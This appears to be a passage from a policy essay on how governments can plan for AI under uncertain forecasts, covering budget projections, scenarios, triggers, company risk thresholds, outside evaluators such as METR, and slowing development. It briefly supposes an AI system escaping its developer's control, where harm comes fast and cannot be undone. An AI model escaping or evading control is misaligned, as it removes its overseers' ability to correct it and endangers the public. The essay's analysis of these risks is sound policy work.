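How late that point comes depends on how easily governments can amend a law. The Centre for Future Generations expected the AI Act to be difficult to amend, yet the 2026 postponement took only about eight months from the Commission's proposal. That is encouraging, but a change that gives companies more time probably meets less resistance than one that gives them new duties.

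Lead times depend partly on the systems a government has in place. Britain's government announced its wage subsidy on 20 March 2020 and took the first claims on 20 April. It could move this quickly because the tax authority already held payroll records for most employees. A government that had to build the payroll system first would have needed years. The speed also led to billions of pounds in losses from fraud and error.

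### What official budget forecasters assume

Budget offices publish some of the longest forecasts that governments use, and these include only a small boost from AI. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to growth and make output 1% larger in 2036, according to Axios' *Deficits to stay high, fiscal trajectory "not sustainable"* (2026). The CBO treats this as an "offsetting factor" to slower growth in the workforce (Fortune, 2026). It projects that total growth will average 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036.

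The Congressional Budget Office (2026) aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes and calls its projections "highly uncertain". In *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), the office gives a two-thirds chance that growth, before adjusting for inflation, will average between 2.7% and 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. That range is 24 times as wide as the assumed effect of AI.

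Even so, the range leaves almost no room for a take-off as Christiano defines it. If the US economy grew normally until the end of 2032 and then doubled in four years, growth over the whole period would average about 9% a year, including inflation. A bell curve fitted to the CBO's range would put the chance of that well below one in 1,000. The CBO doesn't claim that its errors follow a bell curve, but anyone who assumes they do will conclude that explosive growth is nearly impossible.

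Much smaller changes in growth can greatly change a government's deficit. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a scenario in which productivity rises by 2.5% a year for five years, up from 1.8% over the last decade, and displaced workers find new jobs. In that scenario, the US deficit in 2035 is 3.7% of output, compared with 6.2% in the baseline.

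The Trump administration assumes the economy will grow 3% a year, and expectations for AI seem to be a significant part of the reason, according to the Washington Examiner opinion column *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026). After ten years, 3% growth would make the economy about 12% larger than the CBO's 1.8% would. The administration projects that growth, tariffs and lower interest rates will together halve the deficit over that time.

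Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) looks 50 years ahead but says its long-run scenarios are not forecasts. Its *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) repeats a central estimate that AI could add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, with alternatives from under 0.1 to 0.8. Because the uncertainty is so great, the OBR bases its long-run scenarios on two past periods. Output in 2075–76 is almost 17% above the baseline if the economy's underlying efficiency improves as quickly as it did in the decades before the 2008 financial crisis, and about 35% below if it improves as slowly as it has since 2009.

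Scenarios based on past eras can't include growth faster than any before. The optimistic case raises productivity growth by only about 0.4 percentage points, which doesn't cover even the OBR's own high estimate for AI, 0.6 points a year above its central estimate.

Faster growth might not fix the public finances. In the optimistic case, debt in 2075–76 is lower than in the baseline by about 120% of annual output, but this is mostly because the OBR assumes that governments don't spend the extra revenue. If spending instead stays at a constant share of output, debt is only slightly lower.

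AI could also shift income from wages to profits, which Britain taxes less. The OBR imagines wages and salaries falling from 40% of output to 20% by 2075–76, with total output unchanged. It puts the average tax rate at 46% on wages and 27% on profits, so the loss of revenue as a share of output is roughly

$$0.20 \times (0.46 - 0.27) = 0.038$$

or nearly 4% of output. The OBR says a fall in wages this large is at the upper end of what researchers have considered.

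Finance ministries therefore can't tell whether AI will ease their problems or make them worse. Douglas Elmendorf, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, has written a paper with Karen Dynan and Louise Sheiner that models how four scenarios, ranging from broad productivity gains to major, permanent job losses, would affect the US budget. He told The Center Square, a news service, that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with the question.

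Governments can revise budgets every year, which limits the damage from a bad projection. The damage is greatest when a government relies on a projection to make a commitment, such as cutting taxes now because it expects AI to make up the lost revenue later.

### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a general problem with controlling technology, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change how it develops, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms and households depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Town planners in 1910, for example, could have made less room for cars, but they had little reason to.

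The International AI Safety Report, an annual review, describes a related "evidence dilemma". If governments act on early evidence, their measures may prove useless or harmful. If they wait for stronger evidence, AI may cause harm before they are ready. According to the 2026 edition, progress could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically by 2030. That range is too wide for a government to tell whether it is acting too early or waiting too long.

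Faster progress makes both dilemmas worse, even if forecasts don't get any less accurate. Suppose that clear evidence of a danger appears *n* doublings before the danger becomes hard to control, that each doubling takes time *D*, and that the policy lead time is *L*. A government that waits for the evidence will be in time only if

$$nD > L$$

If *n* is six, a doubling time of 196 days gives the government 39 months. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took 32 months to produce, so they would be ready in time. With a doubling time of four months, the government has only 24 months, and the same duties would arrive eight months late. Nobody knows what *n* is, and it could be negative if the first clear evidence is the disaster itself.

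### Which decisions are most exposed?

Weak forecasts do the most harm to decisions that take a long time to carry out, are hard to reverse, and depend on when AI reaches some level of ability. Few decisions have all three features. The lead times below are rough estimates.

| Decision | Lead time | Can the government reverse it? | Does it depend on a date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| School curricula | Several years to write, over a decade to teach | Slowly, and former pupils don't get the years back | Heavily for job skills, little for reading and mathematics |
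| Power grids | Often a decade | Hardly at all once built | Partly, since others can use the power if AI doesn't |
| Benefits | Weeks if a payment system exists, otherwise years | Easily in law, less so in politics | Little |
| AI safety rules | One to seven years | Yes, but often slowly | Heavily if aimed at a particular ability |
| Emergency powers | Days if the law is already in place | Yes, if they expire automatically | Little |

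A child who starts school at five in 2026 will leave at 18 in 2039. By then, general AI will have existed for years if the forecasters on Metaculus are right, but will still be more than a decade away if the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are. Training pupils for one particular office job relies on the second forecast being right, while teaching them to read well is reasonable under either.

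Grid planners also have to act long before they know what demand will be. Their mistakes are expensive but not catastrophic. If they expect too many data centres, customers pay for lines that stand partly idle until demand from electric cars and heating catches up. If they expect too few, new data centres may wait years for a connection.

Numerical targets are especially vulnerable to weak forecasting because they are forecasts as much as plans. In July 2026 China decided not to set a target for how many urban jobs it would create over the next five years. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which relays a report by the newsletter Platformer, describes this as a first. China may have had other reasons, but economists could have offered little guidance on how AI would affect jobs. In a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists, half expected AI to cause no net change in jobs,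 five expected losses and three expected gains. Without a target, China can still support people who lose their jobs.

Emergency powers need the least forecasting when used, because officials are responding to something that has already happened. The difficulty comes earlier, when legislators decide what the powers should allow. If legislators write the powers broadly enough to cover a danger they can't describe, a government could use them for something else.

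The planning argument is strongest against safety rules that name a particular ability. Such rules can take years, so they may come into force after the systems they were meant for, and that delay could be disastrous. The argument is weak against benefits and general duties such as keeping records.

### Should governments wait or act now?

Uncertainty about AI leads some people to want action now and others to want patience. *We Must Act Now*, a July 2026 statement by economists, calls for action now. According to IBTimes UK's *AI May Give Us Only a Few Years*, the four-sentence statement asks leaders to prepare for AI's economic effects, not to slow AI down. It calls for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people, as quoted in MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

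The organisers don't claim to know what is coming. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release, *We Must Act Now* (2026), Tom Cunningham compares the situation to driving in fog. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, took the statement as an admission that economists are flying blind on AI. Anton Korinek, an economist on leave at Anthropic, argues in the release that this uncertainty is a reason to hurry. He says "waiting for certainty means arriving too late", because societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

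The OBR makes a similar case about Britain's debt. In its baseline scenario, to keep debt at 95% of output, a government would have to improve its annual budget balance by 3.8% of output if it acted in 2031–32, or by about 8% if it waited until the early 2050s. The OBR adds that uncertainty is no reason to ignore the problem. The comparison with AI is imperfect. An ageing population pushes spending in a known direction, so a government that acts early can be fairly sure it is doing the right kind of thing, but it can't be sure whether AI will raise or lower tax revenue.

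The statement avoids this difficulty by making no specific recommendations. The Decoder points out that it uses conditional language throughout and names no policies or timelines. That helps explain how Acemoglu, who expects AI to do very little for productivity in the near term, could sign it alongside people who expect a transformation. Economists with very different forecasts can agree that preparation is worthwhile, but they might agree much less about whether to tax AI or pay for a national retraining scheme.

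The best argument for waiting is that governments would learn something in the meantime. The Centre for Future Generations wants governments to become more agile, but it also warns that the EU's rules risk being premature and could lock institutions into an approach that doesn't fit how AI develops. The first draft of the EU's AI Act supports this concern, since it came out only 19 months before ChatGPT and left a large gap. Companies would also have paid to comply with rules aimed at the wrong systems. And if AI spreads through the economy slowly, a year's delay may do little harm.

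Simple arithmetic shows when each side is right. Suppose that a rule costs 10 units and prevents harm worth 30 if a danger turns out to be real, which has a 40% chance. Acting now is worth $0.4 \times 30 - 10 = 2$ units on average. Suppose also that waiting a year would settle whether the danger is real, but that a fraction *f* of the harm would happen during that year. The government would then pay for the rule only if it was needed, so waiting is worth

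$$0.4 \times \big(30(1-f) - 10\big) = 8 - 12f$$

Acting now is better than waiting if *f*, the share of the harm that would come before the evidence does, is above one half, and worse if it is below. Both sides can accept the same forecast and still disagree about whether to wait, because they have different estimates of *f*.

For job losses, *f* is probably small, because firms take years to reorganise their work and a government can compensate people afterwards, at least with money. A government can then reasonably delay a costly programme such as national retraining, but not cheap preparations such as better employment statistics. For an AI system that escapes its developer's control, *f* could be close to one, because most of the harm might occur in the first few weeks and be impossible to undo. A government would also learn less by waiting than the example assumes, because a year without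 an escape wouldn't prove that the next system was safe.

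## How can governments plan without a reliable forecast?

Suppose a government is deciding whether to prepare for a fast transition to very powerful AI. Preparing costs 10 units. A fast transition would cost the country 100 if it was unprepared and 30 if it was prepared, while a slow one would cost nothing. If *p* is the chance of a fast transition, preparing costs 10 + 30*p* on average and not preparing costs 100*p*. Preparing is therefore better when

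$$p > \frac{10}{100-30} = \frac{10}{70} \approx 14\%$$

The government should prepare for the transition whether the chance of it is 20% or 60%, and it can do so without knowing whether the transition would come in 2028 or 2035.

The answer changes if preparing is more expensive or does harm. For example, a safety law might keep useful medical software off the market, with no benefit to offset that loss if the transition turned out to be slow.

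| Version of the example | Preparing pays if the chance of a fast transition is above |
|---|---|
| As above | 14% |
| Preparing costs 30 | 43% |
| Preparing costs 10 and does 20 of harm if the transition is slow | 33% |
| Preparing costs 10 but has only an even chance of being ready in time | 29% |
| Preparing costs 70 or more | Never |

The date of the transition matters again in the fourth row, because a five-year programme won't help if the transition comes in three. A government needs hardly any forecast to choose preparations that are cheap, harmless and quick, but it needs a fairly good one to justify those that are expensive, harmful or slow.

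The costs in the example are as hard to estimate as the probability, because someone first has to work out what a fast transition would do to the country and which preparations would help.

### Scenarios without odds

Scenario planners describe several different futures and ask how a policy would do in each, without asking which is most likely. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how British officials built theirs. In 2023 they and more than 70 experts picked five uncertainties: how capable AI would be, who would have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how countries would get on. They gave each two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. They removed the combinations that made no sense, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five most varied and informative.

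The 2026 update treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty. In its "Take-Off" scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental work. The economy grows substantially, but many people lose their jobs and developers neglect safety as they race each other. The office leaves the British government's actions out of every scenario so that a department can add its policy and see what difference it makes.

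The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published a similar exercise. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four paths:

| Path | AI systems in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do many tasks that take a person hours, but unreliably, much as in late 2025 |
| Progress slows | Do well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days |
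| Progress continues | Do many professional computer tasks that take a person a month |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at mental work |

The paper's four paths for AI are based on published research, expert interviews and extrapolated trends. For each path, the paper scores AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, such as language and physical manipulation, but it gives no probabilities for the paths. It argues that the evidence could not rule out any of the four, and the experts consulted had little confidence in their own predictions.

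Scenarios also go out of date. The OECD paper uses evidence up to October 2025 and cites a doubling time of seven months for the length of task AI can complete. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could do one-hour tasks 80% of the time. Reaching tasks that take a working month would require about 7.4 more doublings. That would take until mid-2030 at seven months per doubling, as in the third path, but only until the summer of 2028 at the recent rate of about four months. A government using the paper today would have to update the third path before testing anything against it.

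Staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have gone furthest in turning scenarios into advice. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop the IMF held in December 2025, where about 50 officials, economists and AI experts considered two futures. In both, AI can do a wide range of mental and physical work by the early 2030s. Firms adopt it gradually and unevenly in one future, and everywhere at once in the other. Participants first worked out what would happen if governments changed nothing, then discussed what governments could do.

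In both futures, taxes on wages would bring in less, and benefits that depend on having had a job would protect fewer people. The participants therefore favoured loosening the link between benefits and employment, taxing capital income and monopoly profits more effectively without crude "robot taxes", and collecting better data on how exposed banks are to AI. They saw a case for something like a universal basic income only in more extreme conditions. Barhoumi and colleagues conclude that there is "no single 'baseline' AI future" for policymakers to assume, so advice has to work across many possible futures.

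The workshop did not test its own advice against a wide range of futures. Both futures it considered assumed rapid technical progress, so nobody asked which measures would waste money if AI stalled. Better data on banks would still be useful in that case, but public spending on AI infrastructure might not be.

#### Can scenarios rank policies?

One objection is that, without probabilities, scenarios don't show a government which policy to choose. If one policy is best in three futures and another is best in the fourth, planners still have to decide how much weight to give the fourth.

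One option is to choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the extra loss compared with the best choice for the future that actually arrives. In the opening example, a government that prepares for a fast transition and gets a slow one has wasted 10, so its regret is 10. A government that doesn't prepare and gets a fast one loses 100 when it could have lost 40, a regret of 60. This rule therefore favors preparing, and the government can apply it without estimating how likely a fast transition is.

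But following the rule amounts to assuming a probability. The rule switches to not preparing when the cost of preparing reaches 35, exactly where a government that put the chance of a fast transition at 50% would switch. The reply therefore works when one mistake is far worse than the other. When the two are similarly bad, planners have to say roughly how likely each future is.

### Testing a plan until it fails

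A handful of scenarios can also miss the combination of events that would make a plan fail. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed robust decision-making to search for such combinations, and Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with a proposed plan and list what they are unsure about. They give each uncertain quantity a wide range and use a computer to test the plan against hundreds or thousands of combinations of values. Then they look for what the failures have in common, change the plan and test it again. They consider how likely the remaining failures are only at the end, and often they need to know only whether the chance is above some level.

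RAND used the method in the 2000s to test the long-term plan of a water agency east of Los Angeles. The plan did badly mainly when the climate became much drier, imported water became scarcer and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could not say how likely this was, but it could use water more efficiently straight away and watch for those conditions.

As a simple example, suppose a government plans to wait for clear evidence of a danger from AI and then take 20 months to pass a rule. It doesn't know how quickly AI ability doubles, or how many doublings separate the first clear evidence from the point where the danger becomes hard to control. The table gives the months available for different combinations of the two.

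| Doubling time | 2 doublings | 4 doublings | 6 doublings | 8 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| 4 months | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| 6 months | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 |
| 8 months | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |

The plan fails in seven of the 16 cases, including every case where the evidence comes only two doublings ahead. If officials drafted the rule in advance and cut the lead time to 10 months, the plan would fail in two. In both, AI is improving fast and the evidence comes late, so the government would have to find the evidence sooner.

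The share of failures depends on which cases whoever drew up the table chose to include, so seven failures in 16 cases doesn't mean a 44% chance of failure. A real study has the same weakness on a larger scale, because a computer can combine only the uncertainties that analysts think to include.

### Triggers

A trigger is an observable condition, chosen in advance, that sets off a planned response. To set one up, a government has to decide what to measure, who will measure it, and what level will set off the response. It also has to prepare the response and specify when the response will end.

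The United States has long used a trigger to extend unemployment benefits. Under the usual rule, unemployed people in a state get extra weeks when the share of insured workers claiming benefits reaches 5% and is at least 20% above its average for the same season in the previous two years. Nobody has to predict the recession or its cause, so the trigger would also respond to job losses from AI, at least among insured workers. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment in many states stayed high but stopped rising. The 20% condition would have ended the extra benefits, so Congress temporarily allowed comparisons with the previous three years.

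A trigger can be better value than preparing at once. Return to the opening example with a 20% chance of a fast transition, where preparing costs 16 on average and doing nothing costs 20. Suppose a trigger costs 2 to set up and gives warning in time with probability *w*, and that the government pays the 10 for preparation only after a warning. If there are no false alarms, the average cost is

$$2 + 0.2 \times \big(40w + 100(1-w)\big) = 22 - 12w$$

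Waiting for a trigger before preparing is cheaper than preparing now if the trigger works more than half the time. If the chance of a fast transition were 50%, the trigger would have to work more than 90% of the time for waiting to be cheaper.

AI companies already use triggers. OpenAI has a threshold for models that could help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, the company had no definitive evidence in July 2025 that its ChatGPT Agent could do this, but it treated the threshold as reached and turned on the safeguards it had prepared. These included closer checks on every biology prompt before the system answered.

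#### A trigger that may have gone off unnoticed

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect AI ability to improve twice as fast as the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research. AI's work on research must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs. By the time it crosses this line, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

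In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the company's early-warning threshold. METR reviewed the report and agreed that the models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If they had, nobody outside could have responded until METR published its review in November.

The case also shows how easily people can disagree about whether a trigger has been met. Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment, thinks it shows that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The company wrote the same week that it might do so imminently. The disagreement is hard to settle by measurement, because METR estimates the acceleration at 1.9 times, with a margin of error that extends well above and below two. The condition about causes is even harder to check, because it depends on how fast progress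 would have been without AI's help.

Anthropic had also run short of good measurements. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reviewed the company's previous risk report, from February. By then, Anthropic's models had reached the top of the scale on most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge the models' abilities.

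A trigger may have no effect even when everyone agrees it has been met. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects a leading laboratory to change its threshold or work around it if a model crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects laboratories to act if a model is obviously dangerous without technically crossing the threshold. The written threshold would then matter less than the judgement of whoever runs the company. Zvi would prefer companies to honour their thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count.

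These are serious problems, but better design would reduce them. A rule can trigger the response unless the company shows that it is below the threshold, so that missing evidence leads to action. OpenAI did roughly this with ChatGPT Agent. The response can also come in stages, with less burdensome steps such as tighter security starting at 1.5 times the old pace and more burdensome ones only at twice the old pace. A false alarm would then do little harm, so there would be less reason to explain it away.

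People outside the company could also set the threshold. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, academics and civil society should help decide what is safe enough, because a failure would harm people who had no say in the decision. A legal threshold would be harder for a company to drop but also harder to correct, as Congress found with unemployment benefit.

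### Preparing institutions early

A trigger is useful only if institutions can respond to it quickly enough. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that many can't. They expect AI to produce a century's worth of new technology in under ten years, and illustrate the difficulty by imagining the last hundred years squeezed into ten. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

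Technology would speed up in this way, but people and institutions mostly would not. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this mismatch to living through the whole century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Elections and court cases would still take as long as they do now, and governments would have little chance to learn by trial and error.

The forecast depends on estimates that human research effort grows by about 4% a year and AI research effort about 25-fold. If the two ever became equal, total effort would grow 13-fold in the following year. Progress would grow by less than that, because ideas get harder to find and experiments take time. The forecast allows for research speeding up far more in mathematics than in drug development.

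Governments can't leave all of these problems for superintelligent AI to solve. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could solve some of them, but others will arrive before it does, and some solutions are possible only beforehand. For example, countries may agree to share power while none of them knows who will be ahead, but a country that already controls superintelligence has much less reason to agree.

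They suggest several things to do now. Governments could remove rules that needlessly stop officials using advanced AI, and developers could build AI tools that help people negotiate and make decisions. Democracies could spread data centres and chip supplies among themselves so that no single group controls them. Lawyers could start designing rules for property in space and for the rights of digital minds.

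These suggestions depend on a forecast to different degrees. Letting officials use better software is cheap and would be useful even if AI progress stalled, so it hardly needs a forecast. Spreading chip factories across several countries is expensive and takes years, so to justify it a government would need either a high probability of an intelligence explosion or another reason, such as protection against war or blockade. Legal research on digital minds costs little, but a law passed too early could lock in the wrong answer.

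### Seeing what happens inside companies

Governments can use triggers and update their scenarios only if they have recent information. Bengio and colleagues now update the International AI Safety Report between its yearly editions, but they have to rely mostly on what companies publish.

Reporting requirements would give governments some of the remaining information. California passed a law in 2025 requiring large AI developers to tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days. Such reports arrive after something has gone wrong, so routine figures would be more useful for planning. These could include the test scores of models that a company uses internally but hasn't released, and the share of its research computing power used to run AI agents. METR needed data of this kind to detect Anthropic's acceleration, which hardly shows in the scores of public models.

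Outside evaluators can check such figures and interview staff about them. METR's work at Anthropic is the best example so far, but the arrangement was voluntary. Anthropic invited METR, chose what to share and could remove material from what METR published. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, KSL reports, although companies give it free use of their models. Even an honest evaluator in that position may have reason to worry about being invited back.

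Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says the company will also have embedded evaluators under a separate commitment. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he argues that reviewers with more access get a clearer picture and can better point out situations like this one.

Anthropic's wish not to help its rivals is a fair reason for cutting details from a public report, but a weaker one for keeping them from a government. Bank supervisors routinely read confidential records that a bank's rivals would want to see. An AI regulator could do the same if it had a legal right of entry, secure systems and staff with the expertise to understand the records. It could also inspect companies that would never have invited METR. Evaluators would not remove all the uncertainty, since METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained unsure what much of the evidence meant.

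### Slowing development

A government can also try to slow AI to a pace its institutions can match. If a danger can be seen six doublings ahead, a rule that takes as long to make as the European Union's duties for general-purpose models would come into force eight months after the danger arrived at the recent pace. At half that pace, it would come into force 16 months before. Making the rule in half the time would also be enough, and no rival country could take advantage of that.

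Extra time also allows more safety research, which is Amodei's main reason for wanting it. Nobody knows how productive that research would be, so it's unclear whether the extra time would be enough. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines two promises that a regulator might make, one to limit the monthly risk of losing control of AI and one to limit delay so that a rival doesn't overtake. The AI Futures Project has suggested a monthly risk limit of 1% for each company. Gan sets the limit on delay at 12 months, because the AI Futures Project thinks a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

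In Gan's example, the most advanced model would exceed the risk limit 57 times over without protection, so safety research would have to halve the risk almost six times. If a laboratory spent all its computing power on safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. Development would take 18 months at full speed, or 30 with the permitted delay. If safety research were half as productive, the halvings alone would take 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of its promises.

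Gan also finds a way to keep both promises if safety research is productive enough. The laboratory works only on safety at first, then follows its original development path. It can do this because its supply of computing power quadruples every year, so a path that would have taken half its computing power takes only an eighth if the laboratory starts a year late. One such plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe at the lowest productivity for which it works. Development at full speed leaves a 75% chance at the productivity Gan assumes. Under the plan, customers lose all the value of AI services for the first two years, and 13% of the value over five years.

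These figures show how the parts of the problem fit together, but they are poor estimates of the risk. The 75% and most of the other inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose team is far more worried about AI than most forecasters.

#### The case against

The Indian Express reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported it. The opponents have good arguments. If one country slows down and its rival doesn't, the rival may take the lead and care less about safety. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country's advantage at only four to eight months. A slowdown also postpones AI's benefits, including medical treatments that would have saved lives. If the transition would have been gentle anyway, the country would have delayed those benefits without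 gaining anything.

Slowing down may not reduce the danger much either. Gan separates the risk of training a stronger model from the risk of running existing models. A pause in training stops the training risk while it lasts, but running existing models remains a risk every month.

A pause could even make the take-off more abrupt, because a laboratory would keep accumulating chips while it waited. In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the speed of research. If a laboratory's computing power quadrupled during a year's pause and it then resumed its usual practices, it would restart at twice its previous speed. The remaining progress to the strongest AI would then take less time than it would have without the pause. Gan's plan avoids this by limiting how much computing power goes into development after the pause. A regulator would have to enforce that limit,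 which would require knowing what each company was using its chips for.

Companies are unlikely to slow down on their own. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, during METR's assessment, which found that his own company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. An agreement binding every leading developer would answer much of the objection about rivals, but only if each could check that the others were complying. Inspectors inside the companies would have to do much of that checking, and countries that doubted one another's inspectors would still have reason to race.
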